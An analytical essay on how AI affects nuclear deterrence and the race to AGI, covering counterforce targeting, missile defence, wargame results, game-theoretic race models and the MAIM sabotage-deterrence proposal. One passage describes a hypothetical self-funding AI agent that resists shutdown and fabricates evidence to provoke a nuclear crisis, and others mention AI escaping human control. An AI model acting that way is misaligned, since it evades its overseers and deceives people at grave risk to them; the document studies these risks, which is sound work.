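Such an attack would also face obstacles. Nuclear states use several networks with different software and frequencies, and parts of them may not be digital. An intruder would probably have to stay inside the system for a long time, and a defender who discovered the intrusion might conclude that a nuclear attack was beginning. The intruder also couldn't test its malware on the real network, so it would have to build a model of a system it knew only through espionage.

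Defenders can use AI too. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) mentions American work on using it to protect the nuclear command network from hackers. Cutting off the leadership also may not prevent retaliation. A British submarine commander who concludes that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country opens a letter from the prime minister, which may order a nuclear response. The Soviet Union built its Perimeter system to allow retaliation in the same situation.

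The calculation for the 200 warheads assumes that each one survives or fails independently. A successful attack on command links would break that assumption, because warheads that depend on the same link can all fail together. Suppose the attacker has only a 90% chance of destroying each warhead, but also a 50% chance of cutting the entire force off from command until the war is over. The probability of no retaliation rises from almost zero to 50%, even though an average of 20 warheads survive undamaged.

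Shared failures can hurt the attacker as well. If its tracking software gives it a 99.9% chance against each warhead, but a new type of decoy has a 10% chance of fooling the software everywhere, its chance of complete success falls from 82% to about 74%. The attacker would have no good way to estimate the decoy's chance of working.

Schneider (2026) argues that the layout of a network largely determines how tempting it is to attack. Passing everything through a few central points makes a network efficient, but gives an enemy a reason to strike those points. In complicated networks that mix nuclear and conventional functions, an attack meant for one function can damage the other. A state that adds more routes for its orders will make its central points less tempting to attack, but has to be careful not to make this unintended damage more likely.

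### Missile defence

A defence against long-range missiles has less than 30 minutes to detect a launch, track what may be hundreds of objects travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound, and hit them. AI could predict their paths sooner and help separate warheads from decoys. It might also help engineers design lighter interceptors.

But a decoy usually costs much less than the interceptor it wastes. The software would have to learn what decoys look like from foreign missile tests, and a rival that knows it is being watched can stage misleading tests. Winter-Levy mentions estimates that an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's, would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years. Even a system that stopped every missile would leave other ways to deliver a bomb, such as Russia's nuclear-powered Poseidon torpedo.

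Pimpale's argument depends on how much each side must spend to counter each weapon the other adds. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. If AI cut the price of the interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the rival would run out first. The defender could then put tens of thousands of interceptors into orbit, an idea the United States dropped after the Cold War because of its cost and is now pursuing again as Golden Dome.

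The accounts that Pimpale cites don't quite support a hundredfold fall in the price of an interceptor. At two American rocket companies, research and administration make up between about half and two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for nothing, costs would fall to between a half and a third of their current level, and the rest of the fall would have to come from cheaper production. Pimpale replies that production costs also include a lot of engineering and testing. A device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can sell for over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. That is a fair point about specialized parts made in small numbers, but it applies less to fuel, metal and launches.

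Missile defence matters most when combined with a first strike, because it then has to stop only the surviving warheads. Suppose the opponent has 200 warheads, a first strike destroys each with 95% probability, and the defence stops 90% of the survivors. On average, ten warheads survive the strike and one gets through. The chance that none gets through is about 37%, whereas the strike or the defence alone would have almost no chance of stopping all 200. A 37% chance is still a terrible bet for an attacker, but it might be enough to frighten the other side.

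### What players did with a way into a rival's nuclear command

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer tested how people behave when they think they can disable an enemy's nuclear arsenal. They ran a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams, at universities, military colleges and other sites in several countries. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour over a border region.

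The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four conditions. Some teams had a cyber weapon that could cut off the neighbour's ability to launch, some learned that the neighbour had such a weapon against them, some were in both positions, and some were in neither. The briefing said the weapon would probably work but that nobody knew for how long. In the first scenario the neighbour stirred up an uprising and seized the region. In the second it invaded, mobilized its nuclear forces and was considering using them first.

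No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, the results were:

| Team's situation | Share that used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| Had the cyber weapon, no weakness of its own | 21% |
| Had the cyber weapon and a weakness | 11% |
| Had a weakness but no cyber weapon | 0% |
| Had neither | 0% |

Many players on teams that knew their own command system was vulnerable said the weakness made them more cautious, partly because they doubted that their weapons would work. These teams did not rush to fire before they lost the ability, which is nearly the opposite of what the fear of surprise attack would predict. The teams with the cyber weapon took the greater risks. In the second scenario more than 80% of them used it, often to prepare for air strikes or other attacks on the neighbour's nuclear forces.

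The researchers blame overconfidence. They had described the cyber weapon and the weakness in almost the same uncertain language, but players tended to trust the weapon and play down the weakness. In the second scenario, just over 30% of the teams without a cyber weapon still included one in their plans.

Vulnerability did increase the danger indirectly, because some of the exposed teams gave launch authority to lower-ranking commanders or planned to automate retaliation. One team ordered its commanders to respond with nuclear weapons if an attack on its command system succeeded, and planned to tell the neighbour about the order. Most teams with the cyber weapon used it in the second scenario, so a cyberattack could trigger nuclear retaliation under such an order.

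The percentages come from few cases, since only 9% of teams overall, or about ten at most, used nuclear weapons in the second scenario. No opponent responded to the teams' moves, and the researchers deliberately gave them a more powerful cyber weapon than a state is likely to have. The game also didn't involve AI, but it is relevant because AI could make such weapons easier to find or easier to believe in.

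### When a state only thinks it is vulnerable

A government that suspects its forces might not survive an attack will want to do something about it, whether or not the suspicion is correct. It can send its launchers out of their bases and have them drive faster. They become harder to hit, but accidents become more likely, and in a crisis a rival may see dispersal as preparation for an attack. The government can also let lower-ranking officers fire if they lose contact with the capital, but then more people could fire by mistake.

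Launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's warheads arrive, protects missiles in silos however well the enemy can track them. But leaders then have to act on sensor readings within minutes, and a false alarm could lead them to start a nuclear war.

A larger arsenal puts less pressure on leaders in a crisis. If an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each warhead, going from 200 warheads to 400 cuts a country's chance of losing them all from 13% to less than 2%. But its rival can't be sure that the extra warheads are only for retaliation, and may build more of its own. Pimpale adds that a country behind in AI could pay more for each new missile than its rival pays to counter it.

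Fear of being disarmed also lowers Ellsberg's threshold for striking first. That threshold was 90% with peace worth 0, striking first −90 and being struck −100. If a government thinks an attack would also leave it disarmed and at the enemy's mercy, it might value being struck at −150, which lowers the threshold to 60%.

It is less clear how much leaders would react to a rival's progress in AI. In early 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies ran randomized crisis games with players who had at least ten years' experience in national security. *Algorithmic Stability*, its report on the games, says that the rival's level of AI had no observable effect on the players' strategy. Perhaps news that a rival has good AI is too vague to act on. Schneider's players were responding to a specific tool that would stop the other side from firing.

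### Better warning, and warnings that confirm a fear

AI could also make a crisis safer. Software that recognized a missile launch sooner would give leaders back some of the time lost to faster missiles, and Horowitz suggests this would let them think more deliberately. Such software might also spot a false alarm that a tired crew would miss.

It is hard to know when to believe software that engineers have to train on simulated attacks. Horowitz expects people to trust a new system too much at first, then too little after accidents, and eventually, with experience, as much as its abilities justify. The first stage is the most dangerous. In experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues, people monitoring a system with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people with no aid. They missed events the aid did not flag and followed its advice even when other, fully reliable indicators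 contradicted it.

The United States already wants two different kinds of sensor, such as satellites and ground radars, to confirm an attack. Scharre and Depp, in War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024), ask whether it should also require two AI systems built with different algorithms and trained on different data. If each system raised a false alarm in one test out of 1,000, and their errors were independent, both would raise a false alarm in the same test only once in a million tests. If both were trained on the same simulations, they might make most of their mistakes together. Scharre and Depp also argue that a system that detects a missile being fuelled should report "fueling" and leave people to decide whether the enemy is "preparing to launch".

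VRYAN, the computer model behind part of the Soviet war scare of 1983, produced that kind of hasty conclusion on a much larger scale. According to an American intelligence review written in 1990 and declassified in 2015, the model weighed about 40,000 military, political and economic factors and expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power. Its makers thought the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike at 60% or more, but by 1984 the figure was about 45%.

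The score could fall even if American leaders' intentions had not changed. Soviet intelligence had assumed that weakness would invite an attack, so its computer model counted the stagnation of the Soviet economy as a growing danger of war. A modern warning system could make the same mistake less visibly, because the simulated attacks it learns from will reflect what its designers expect the enemy to do.

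Someone could also feed false evidence to an AI that looks for an opponent's nuclear forces. Strategists call a war between two nuclear states "catalytic" when a third party sets it off. Panda (2026) suggests in *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* that the third party could be an AI agent that earns money to pay for its own computing and has become hard to shut down. During a crisis, the agent might pose online as a trusted analyst and publish fabricated evidence that one side has moved warheads to a forward base. It might do this only to distract two governments that were about to regulate the computers it runs on. This is speculation about an agent that may not exist yet, and people could attempt the same fraud.

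### How fast one side learns and the other adapts

Horowitz, like Winter-Levy and Lalwani, expects a disarming strike to remain very difficult. Unlike them, he sees the danger mainly in countries that already feel insecure, such as North Korea or Pakistan, which may be more tempted to automate. This suggests that if AI makes weaker nuclear states easier to disarm, those states will also have the strongest reasons to use AI recklessly.

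Winter-Levy and Lalwani see the main question as whether AI improves faster than rivals can adjust. If it does, one side's nuclear forces could at times be vulnerable. They doubt that a president would attack even then. An adviser might say that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon, but to act on that, the president would have to risk the country on a claim that nobody could test.

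Accounts of what armed forces are doing now also differ. Scharre and Depp write that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), describes the American, Chinese and Russian armed forces as racing to put AI into nuclear command as well as conventional systems. Even if Scharre and Depp are right, Russia and China may not be very reassured, because the software most likely to find their launchers would be used for intelligence analysis, which is one of the Pentagon's priorities.

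Better analysis of images an intelligence agency already had would also be the hardest kind of progress for rivals to see. If the United States launched thousands of radar satellites or interceptors, as Pimpale imagines, its rivals would see the launches and have time to respond. With image analysis, they would have to guess how much it had improved, and a nervous government might put its missiles on launch on warning because of a breakthrough that had never happened.

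## The race to artificial general intelligence as a contest without retaliation

A country that fears an attack on its missiles still hopes that some would survive to be fired back. Some writers worry that the loser of the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work, would have no way to retaliate. The first state to build AGI might gain a decisive advantage, a lead so large that rivals could neither resist it nor catch up. But a system built in a hurry might escape human control and ruin everyone, including countries that had held back.

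Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, puts both possibilities into a formal model. Tan works in finance and borrows from the theory of when a firm should make an irreversible investment, which usually advises waiting if a mistake would be very costly. Nuclear deterrence similarly relies on the prospect of disaster to make both sides hold back, but in Tan's model that prospect has no such effect, however large the disaster.

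### The suicide region

Two identical states are developing AGI, and each must decide whether to deploy it or wait. The state that deploys first pays a cost *I*. With probability *p* the system works as intended and that state wins a prize worth *V*. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each state *D*. The state that comes second gets nothing if the system works and suffers the same catastrophe if it fails. On average, the two positions are worth:

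- **Going first:** *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*
- **Coming second:** −(1 − *p*)*D*

Safety research raises *p*, though each year adds less than the one before. If one year of research brings *p* to 20%, five years bring it to about 67%.

Going first is better than coming second whenever *V* > *I*/*p*. The catastrophe appears in both payoffs, so it does not affect the comparison. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

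A state can still expect to lose by going first, because deploying is better than nothing happening only if *V* > (*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*)/*p*. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the suicide region. A state there expects deployment to do it more harm than good, but deploys anyway because coming second would be worse.

Suppose *I* is 10, *D* is 1,000 and *p* is 50%. The suicide region then covers prizes from 20 to 1,020. For a prize of 500, going first is worth −260 and coming second is worth −500. Doubling *D* raises the upper limit to 2,020, but a state will still race for any prize above 20. A worse catastrophe therefore only increases the number of cases where states deploy against their own interests.

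### The comparison with a first strike

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. Let *p* now be the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, and *D* the damage from retaliation if it doesn't. A state that waits keeps the peace, which is worth 0. Striking pays only if the prize exceeds (*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*)/*p*. With the same values of *I* and *D*, the thresholds are:

| Chance of success | Prize needed to justify a first strike | Prize needed to make racing better than coming second |
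|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,100 | 100 |
| 50% | 1,020 | 20 |
| 90% | About 122 | About 11 |

A secure second-strike capability pushes a nuclear attack's chance of success towards zero, so the prize needed to justify the attack becomes enormous. Greater damage from retaliation, *D*, also raises this threshold, but in the race to artificial general intelligence *D* has no effect on it. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, makes the same argument in plain language and says that mutually assured destruction becomes "merely a baseline condition".

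However, the formula for a first strike is the same as the one for the top of the suicide region. The two columns differ because Tan assumes that waiting brings a nuclear state peace, whereas in the race the rival deploys anyway. Nuclear strategists also worried about a version of the second situation, in which a government was convinced that an attack was coming.

### If the rival might also wait

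Ellsberg's threshold for striking first also works with Tan's numbers. If both states hold back, each gets 0. Going first is worth −260 and coming second −500, so deploying is better only if the rival is more than 260/500, or 52%, likely to deploy. If the loss from the catastrophe is 10,000 instead of 1,000, the payoffs become −4,760 and −5,000, and the threshold rises to about 95%. A larger catastrophe therefore does deter a state unless it is sure that its rival will deploy, which is the special case Tan's result describes.

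Tan defends this assumption by saying the model describes a race already under way, in which the rival's acceleration is the default. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, look at an earlier decision, in which two countries choose between a normal pace and a faster, riskier one. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the second gets *B*. If only one country accelerates, the other still has a probability *x*, below one half, of finishing first. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c* to reflect the added danger.

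Accelerating alone improves a country's expected reward by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.2, the gain is 24. When *c* is below 24, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by accelerating regardless of what the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. When *c* is above 24, each prefers the normal pace as long as the other keeps to it. But a country that expects the other to accelerate will accelerate too, because it will bear *c* either way.

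Game theorists call this second situation a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both stay at their posts, and each will run after a rabbit if he thinks the other is about to leave. Tan's suicide region is also a stag hunt if both states can wait. Neither wants to deploy if the other holds back, but each wants to be first if the other is going to deploy. The model therefore shows what happens when trust fails, but not that rational states must race.

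Katzke and Futerman (2024) made a similar argument in *The Manhattan Trap*, calling the situation a trust dilemma. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* (2026), a LessWrong essay, calculates when a prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance of doom is enough to make restraint the best reply to restraint. This is the same critical risk formula, applied to a state that loses nothing by conceding. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that accumulating existential risks can create conditions for cooperation, although powerful new weapons and the option of a pre-emptive strike make the contest less stable.

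The race is therefore closest to a nuclear standoff in which both sides' missiles are vulnerable to a first strike. States with secure submarines can wait even if they expect an attack, because the submarines would survive to retaliate. A state that waits in the AGI race has no equivalent means of retaliation if its rival's lead proves decisive.

Holding back could also make the rival's system safer, because the rival would have less reason to hurry. Suppose a state's restraint would raise its rival's chance of deploying safely from 50% to 60%, while its own chance if it deployed first stayed at 50%. Going first would then add 10 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, and the prize needed to justify it would rise from 20 to 220. But a state's belief that it is safer than its rival can give it an extra motive to go first. If it put its own chance of deploying safely at 50% and its rival's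 at 48%, it would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. Tan calls this motive the "saviour premium" and finds the same reasoning in public statements by the heads of AI companies.

Tan expects the warning from a limited AI accident to have little effect by itself, because it would change only the states' estimate of *D*. Tan also expects it to speed up the race if each state trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. But an accident that frightened both governments could also make each think the other is more likely to wait.

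### Would a lead be decisive?

People who believe the leader could gain a decisive advantage expect AI to speed up its own development. Each system would help build a better one, and the leader might pull away before anyone could respond. The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think that if AI development continues without an agreement to slow down, the world will probably make a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. At that pace, a six-month lead would equal five years of ordinary progress.

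In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that even a large lead in AGI would give a state military control over a nuclear-armed rival. He points to North Korea, whose nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion even though its economy is tiny compared with that of the United States. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk. AGI might make a state much stronger in conventional war without helping it in a nuclear crisis. The state would also need factories, training and thousands of human decisions before it could use a brilliant new weapon.

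Fearon sees little value in defining a superintelligence whose abilities nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They compare people wondering whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a fair warning against confidence, but it gives no reason to expect that a superintelligence would do what the winning government wanted.

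Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, instead doubt that the leader would be far enough ahead. An AI 15 generations ahead of its rivals might be decisive when one a single generation ahead is not. Rivals can also catch up by stealing a model, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the leading AI companies will soon be able to keep out a determined state. Rapid self-improvement might increase the lead, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its system, and then no state would have the advantage.

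Recent measurements suggest a lead of months. Many compare the best closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The leading open-weight models now come from China, according to the newsletter Interconnects, which describes a gap of about six months as "holding steady".

- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag between January and May 2026 at four months.
- *How far behind are open models?*, which uses 17 tests, finds a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones.
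- The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model at the time, in July 2026. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, reports that it beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published.

The private tests are probably more reliable, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. All these comparisons leave out unreleased models, so the leaders may be further ahead than the results show. A gap of four to ten months still looks too small to be decisive at today's rate of progress, but it might be enough if AI made research ten times faster.

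In Tan's model, a smaller prize would not stop the race, because the catastrophe cancels out and almost any prize is then worth racing for. The size of the prize matters much more when the rival might wait. If it falls from 500 to 100, going first is worth −460, and a state must be 92% sure that its rival will deploy, up from 52%, for racing to be worthwhile. Doubts about a decisive advantage and hopes of mutual restraint therefore reinforce each other.

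### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum combine these doubts in an argument that racing is against a country's own interests. They start with payoffs that favour racing and change one at a time:

| | Neither races | You race alone | Both race | Only your rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A race is more dangerous than its supporters think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
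| Winning may not be decisive | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings further benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The dangers in the second row go beyond AI that disobeys its makers. A government could misuse an obedient AGI, or a rival could go to war to stop an AGI from being finished. Technical safety research would not remove these dangers, and a race would leave too little time for political agreements. A race would also make the technical research less useful, because learning that a system is unsafe helps only if its developer can stop.

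The numbers only rank the outcomes. In the third row, racing is still never worse than holding back. The last change matters most because restraint becomes the better reply to restraint only when cooperation raises the value of the first column from 3 to 5. Yet Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that there are few concrete proposals for enforcing an agreement. They expect inspectors to be able to monitor large data centres, but better algorithms may eventually make such centres unnecessary. Tan adds that monitoring could calm the early stages of a race but trigger a sprint at the end, because a state that saw its rival about to finish might launch an unsafe system of its own.

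Even in the last row, a country does better by racing if its rival is certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on that case because they consider such certainty unrealistic. A country's choices also affect its rival's, so a government that races because it thinks its rival is racing may make that belief come true.

It therefore matters whether China is racing. Rendall and colleagues find no clear public sign that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States have done almost all the work of constructing and promoting the story of a race. American policy has been inconsistent. President Trump has said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but the government has also allowed sales of powerful Nvidia H200 chips to China under certain conditions. This evidence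 counts against the idea that a race is inevitable, but it would not reassure a government that suspected a secret programme.

Rendall and colleagues describe a "triple risk" for the United States, which could lose the race, provoke a war or help to create an AI that nobody controls. They are cautious about predicting war, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and attacking a nuclear-armed country's data centres would be extraordinarily dangerous. But the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and a government might do so again if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

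Sarah Kreps, writing in the same collection as Fearon, thinks the greater danger is a long period of uncertainty about who is ahead, and that a faster, more open race might therefore be safer. Miles Brundage, another contributor, argues that speed makes developers cut corners on safety. A race that is both fast and open would also be hard to arrange, because competitors have strong reasons to keep their best ideas secret.

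Supporters of racing also appeal to safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment. Rendall and colleagues object that this plan works only if China refrains from attacking while the United States wins the race, and then either accepts American terms or can be disarmed with tolerable losses. The plan also requires an American government that would use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would do so.

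They would rather have the United States share what it learns about keeping AI under control, much as it told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. No state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. In Tan's model, raising the chance of safe deployment from 50% to 90% for both states shrinks the suicide region from prizes between 20 and 1,020 to prizes between about 11 and 122. Sharing safety knowledge would help even if the two governments never trusted each other enough to stop racing.

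### Making the winner pay

Tan's own remedies change the payoffs. One is a large deposit that a developer would forfeit if it deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate. Only whoever went first would lose the deposit, so the cost would not cancel out. It would partly replace the deterrent that retaliation provides in a nuclear standoff. To cover the harm to both states, the deposit would have to be twice *D*, which Tan accepts nobody could pay, but a smaller one would still narrow the suicide region.

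The other remedy is to promise the loser a share of the prize. In the example with a 50% chance of success, that share would have to be about 49.5%. But a winner with a decisive advantage could break its promise, and the loser could not enforce it. The deposit needs an authority that both states would obey, and none exists. Some strategists have therefore looked for a threat that a state could carry out before its rival finished, such as sabotaging the rival's AI project.

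## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed deterrence by sabotage in the paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running Scale AI at the time. They argued that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project before letting the rival turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance. A state that expects this has less reason to attempt such a project. They called the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a play on MAD. Critics at several research institutes objected, and Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

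### Description and advice

A government whose rival is close to superintelligence has reason to fear that the rival will gain a decisive advantage, perhaps including defences good enough to cancel nuclear deterrence, or that the rival will lose control of the system. Promises would not help much. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise that a superintelligence had only peaceful purposes. Fearon argues that nuclear weapons would protect a country that fell behind, but this addresses only the fear of a rival's decisive advantage.

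Hendrycks and Khoja expect both dangers to come from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research by themselves, with little human oversight, and each generation designs the next.

A state that wanted to stop a rival's AI project could begin with espionage, to learn what the rival was building and where. Its hackers or agents could then secretly sabotage a training run, so that the finished model performed badly and the developers did not know why. If that failed, the state could openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling system or power supply. As a last resort, it could bomb the data centre. Each step is harder to deny than the one before and gives the victim more reason to retaliate.

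MAIM both describes the current situation between states and recommends what they should do. It holds that the leading AI powers can already sabotage one another's projects and have good reason to. There is better evidence that they can do this than that they intend to. Advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that give off too much heat to bury easily. Most AI companies have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

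It is less clear whether a government would use this ability. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubt that governments would have the foresight to act in time. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that spy agencies and cyber commands routinely prepare such operations. That is probably true, but preparing an operation does not mean that a president would approve it.

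No government has publicly adopted MAIM as policy, and none appears to have formally rejected it. Some may be preparing sabotage in secret, but a plan can't deter rivals who don't know about it, as Yarynich complained about Perimeter. If AI companies expected foreign states to attack their most advanced projects, they would be unlikely to leave their security so lax. States may therefore already be vulnerable to one another's sabotage without being deterred by it.

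The advice is meant to make deterrence work without leading to war. Governments should tell each other which projects they would regard as a threat and how they would respond, starting with mild measures. They should build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid protecting them so heavily that a rival concludes it must strike now or lose the chance. They should also open these centres to some form of inspection. A government could accept this advice while doubting that MAIM describes the present.

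### How it differs from MAD

The two names suggest a closer likeness than there is. Hendrycks and Khoja say themselves that MAD rests on retaliation and MAIM on pre-emption.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What sets off the response | A nuclear attack | Signs that a rival is nearing superintelligence |
| What the response does | Devastates the attacker | Stops or delays the rival's project |
| When it comes | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
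| How often a state may have to do it | Once, if ever | Each time the rival rebuilds |
| What keeps the peace | Weapons that can survive an attack | Projects that cannot |

MAIM's one clear advantage is credibility. It threatens to deny a rival advanced AI through sabotage, and a state that carried out the threat would be protecting itself. The threat therefore avoids the Cold War doubt about whether an American president would risk New York to defend Paris. This also answers part of Wildeford and Delaney's criticism that MAIM lacks the reliable retaliation of MAD, since sabotage can stop a project without retaliation.

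That advantage comes with a timing problem. According to Podvig, Soviet leaders could wait for nuclear explosions before deciding anything, because enough of their missiles would survive. A government that relies on MAIM has to act on a forecast, because it would be too late to act once it had proof that its rival has a superintelligence.

Each act of sabotage also makes the next one harder. A state can parade the same missile every year, but once it has used a flaw in a rival's software, the rival will find and repair it. However, Hendrycks and Khoja hope only that MAIM will hold for some years, until states can move to a verifiable arrangement.

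Restraint also requires states to give up more under MAIM than under MAD. Under MAD, a state complies by not launching missiles, which it had little wish to do anyway. But most of the leading AI companies plan to automate their own research, so a demand to stop is close to compellence, and a state that gave way would need to know that its rival had stopped too. Suppose the United States threatened sabotage to halt a Chinese project, then continued its own. China would have complied and would still face the danger it feared most. MAIM deals with this problem only if each side can sabotage the other about equally well.

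### Seeing the danger in time

The United States and China may not be able to judge each other's AI progress accurately. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold judges that China has the easier task, because American companies guard their secrets poorly and American society is more open to spying. But he worries most that both governments will misread what they see.

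Governments tracking a rival's AI progress would mostly be watching its chips, data centres and computing power. Better algorithms can matter as much but don't show up in satellite images, so governments could miss an important advance. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost far less to develop than leading American ones, and senior officials in Washington said it had surprised them. A government could also see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service and wrongly conclude that it was racing to superintelligence.

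A short calculation shows how often such alarms could be false. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any year that a rival is making a real bid for superintelligence. An intelligence agency would detect 90% of real bids, but it would also raise the alarm in 10% of the years without one. The chance that an alarm is correct is then

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32

About two in three alarms would be false, but a government might still reasonably act on all of them. If a rival's success would do it 1,000 units of harm, and reliable sabotage would do it 100 through retaliation and broken relations, sabotage is the better choice whenever the chance of a real bid for AI dominance is above 10%.

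Spying would not necessarily reduce the errors. An agent who gets close enough to check on a model may be close enough to steal it, so the government being spied on has reason to keep all agents out. Nuclear powers usually gain by making their forces seem formidable, but under MAIM each side would want to look further behind than it is, because a government that boasts of its progress risks an attack.

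Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they argue that the problem comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had thought of MAIM. Their answer is incomplete. Governments would misread each other anyway, but a false alarm does more harm if they have already decided to respond to alarms with sabotage.

A better reply is that MAIM would also push states towards verification. Inspectors could use AI to help examine data centres, and chips could report their location. Governments rarely welcome foreign inspectors, and Hendrycks and Khoja think they would do so only if the alternative were worse. There is some precedent, since Washington and Moscow set up a hotline and signed a partial nuclear test ban within a year of the Cuban crisis. But those agreements followed a frightening crisis, and neither required inspectors on the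 other side's territory.

### Where to draw the line

A threat works better if the target knows what it must not do. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that "AGI" is too vague a term for this purpose and suggest drawing the line at recursion instead. If a huge number of AIs were designing the next generation without human help, they say, sabotage would clearly be justified. They do not think the line has to be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold. Laws also rely on inexact terms such as "reasonable".

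These comparisons are weaker than they look. Everyone notices when a country's power grid goes down, but a company could go from automating half of its research to nearly all of it without any outsider noticing. And while a court can decide afterwards what was reasonable, no court would settle a dispute over AI automation before missiles were launched.

Abecassis adds that a recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections of months to years. If those prove wrong, they say, states could use inspections to enforce an earlier line. That line would have to be based on something inspectors can measure.

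OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, and cross each one only once they could understand and monitor their systems well enough. The company's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November 2026 in *People must remain in control of the future*. They were addressing other companies and threatened nobody with sabotage, but a state that wanted to forbid AI above a certain level would also need a way to measure that level.

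Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word or part of a word. If it always gives the correct option a probability of 25%, its perplexity is 4, as though it were guessing among four equally likely options. At 50%, its perplexity is 2. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, which they call pretraining loss because it measures a model after the first stage of training, when it has only learned to predict text.

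Developers could soon reach a limit on perplexity. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined figures that OpenAI had published for 13 of its models. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the new pace, developers would reach a limit set 0.05 below the latest model's log perplexity in less than four months, compared with more than two years at the old pace.

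Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the equivalent curve for Anthropic and offered to work on shared measures, but pointed out that pretraining loss does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general scale of capability. A cap on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own.

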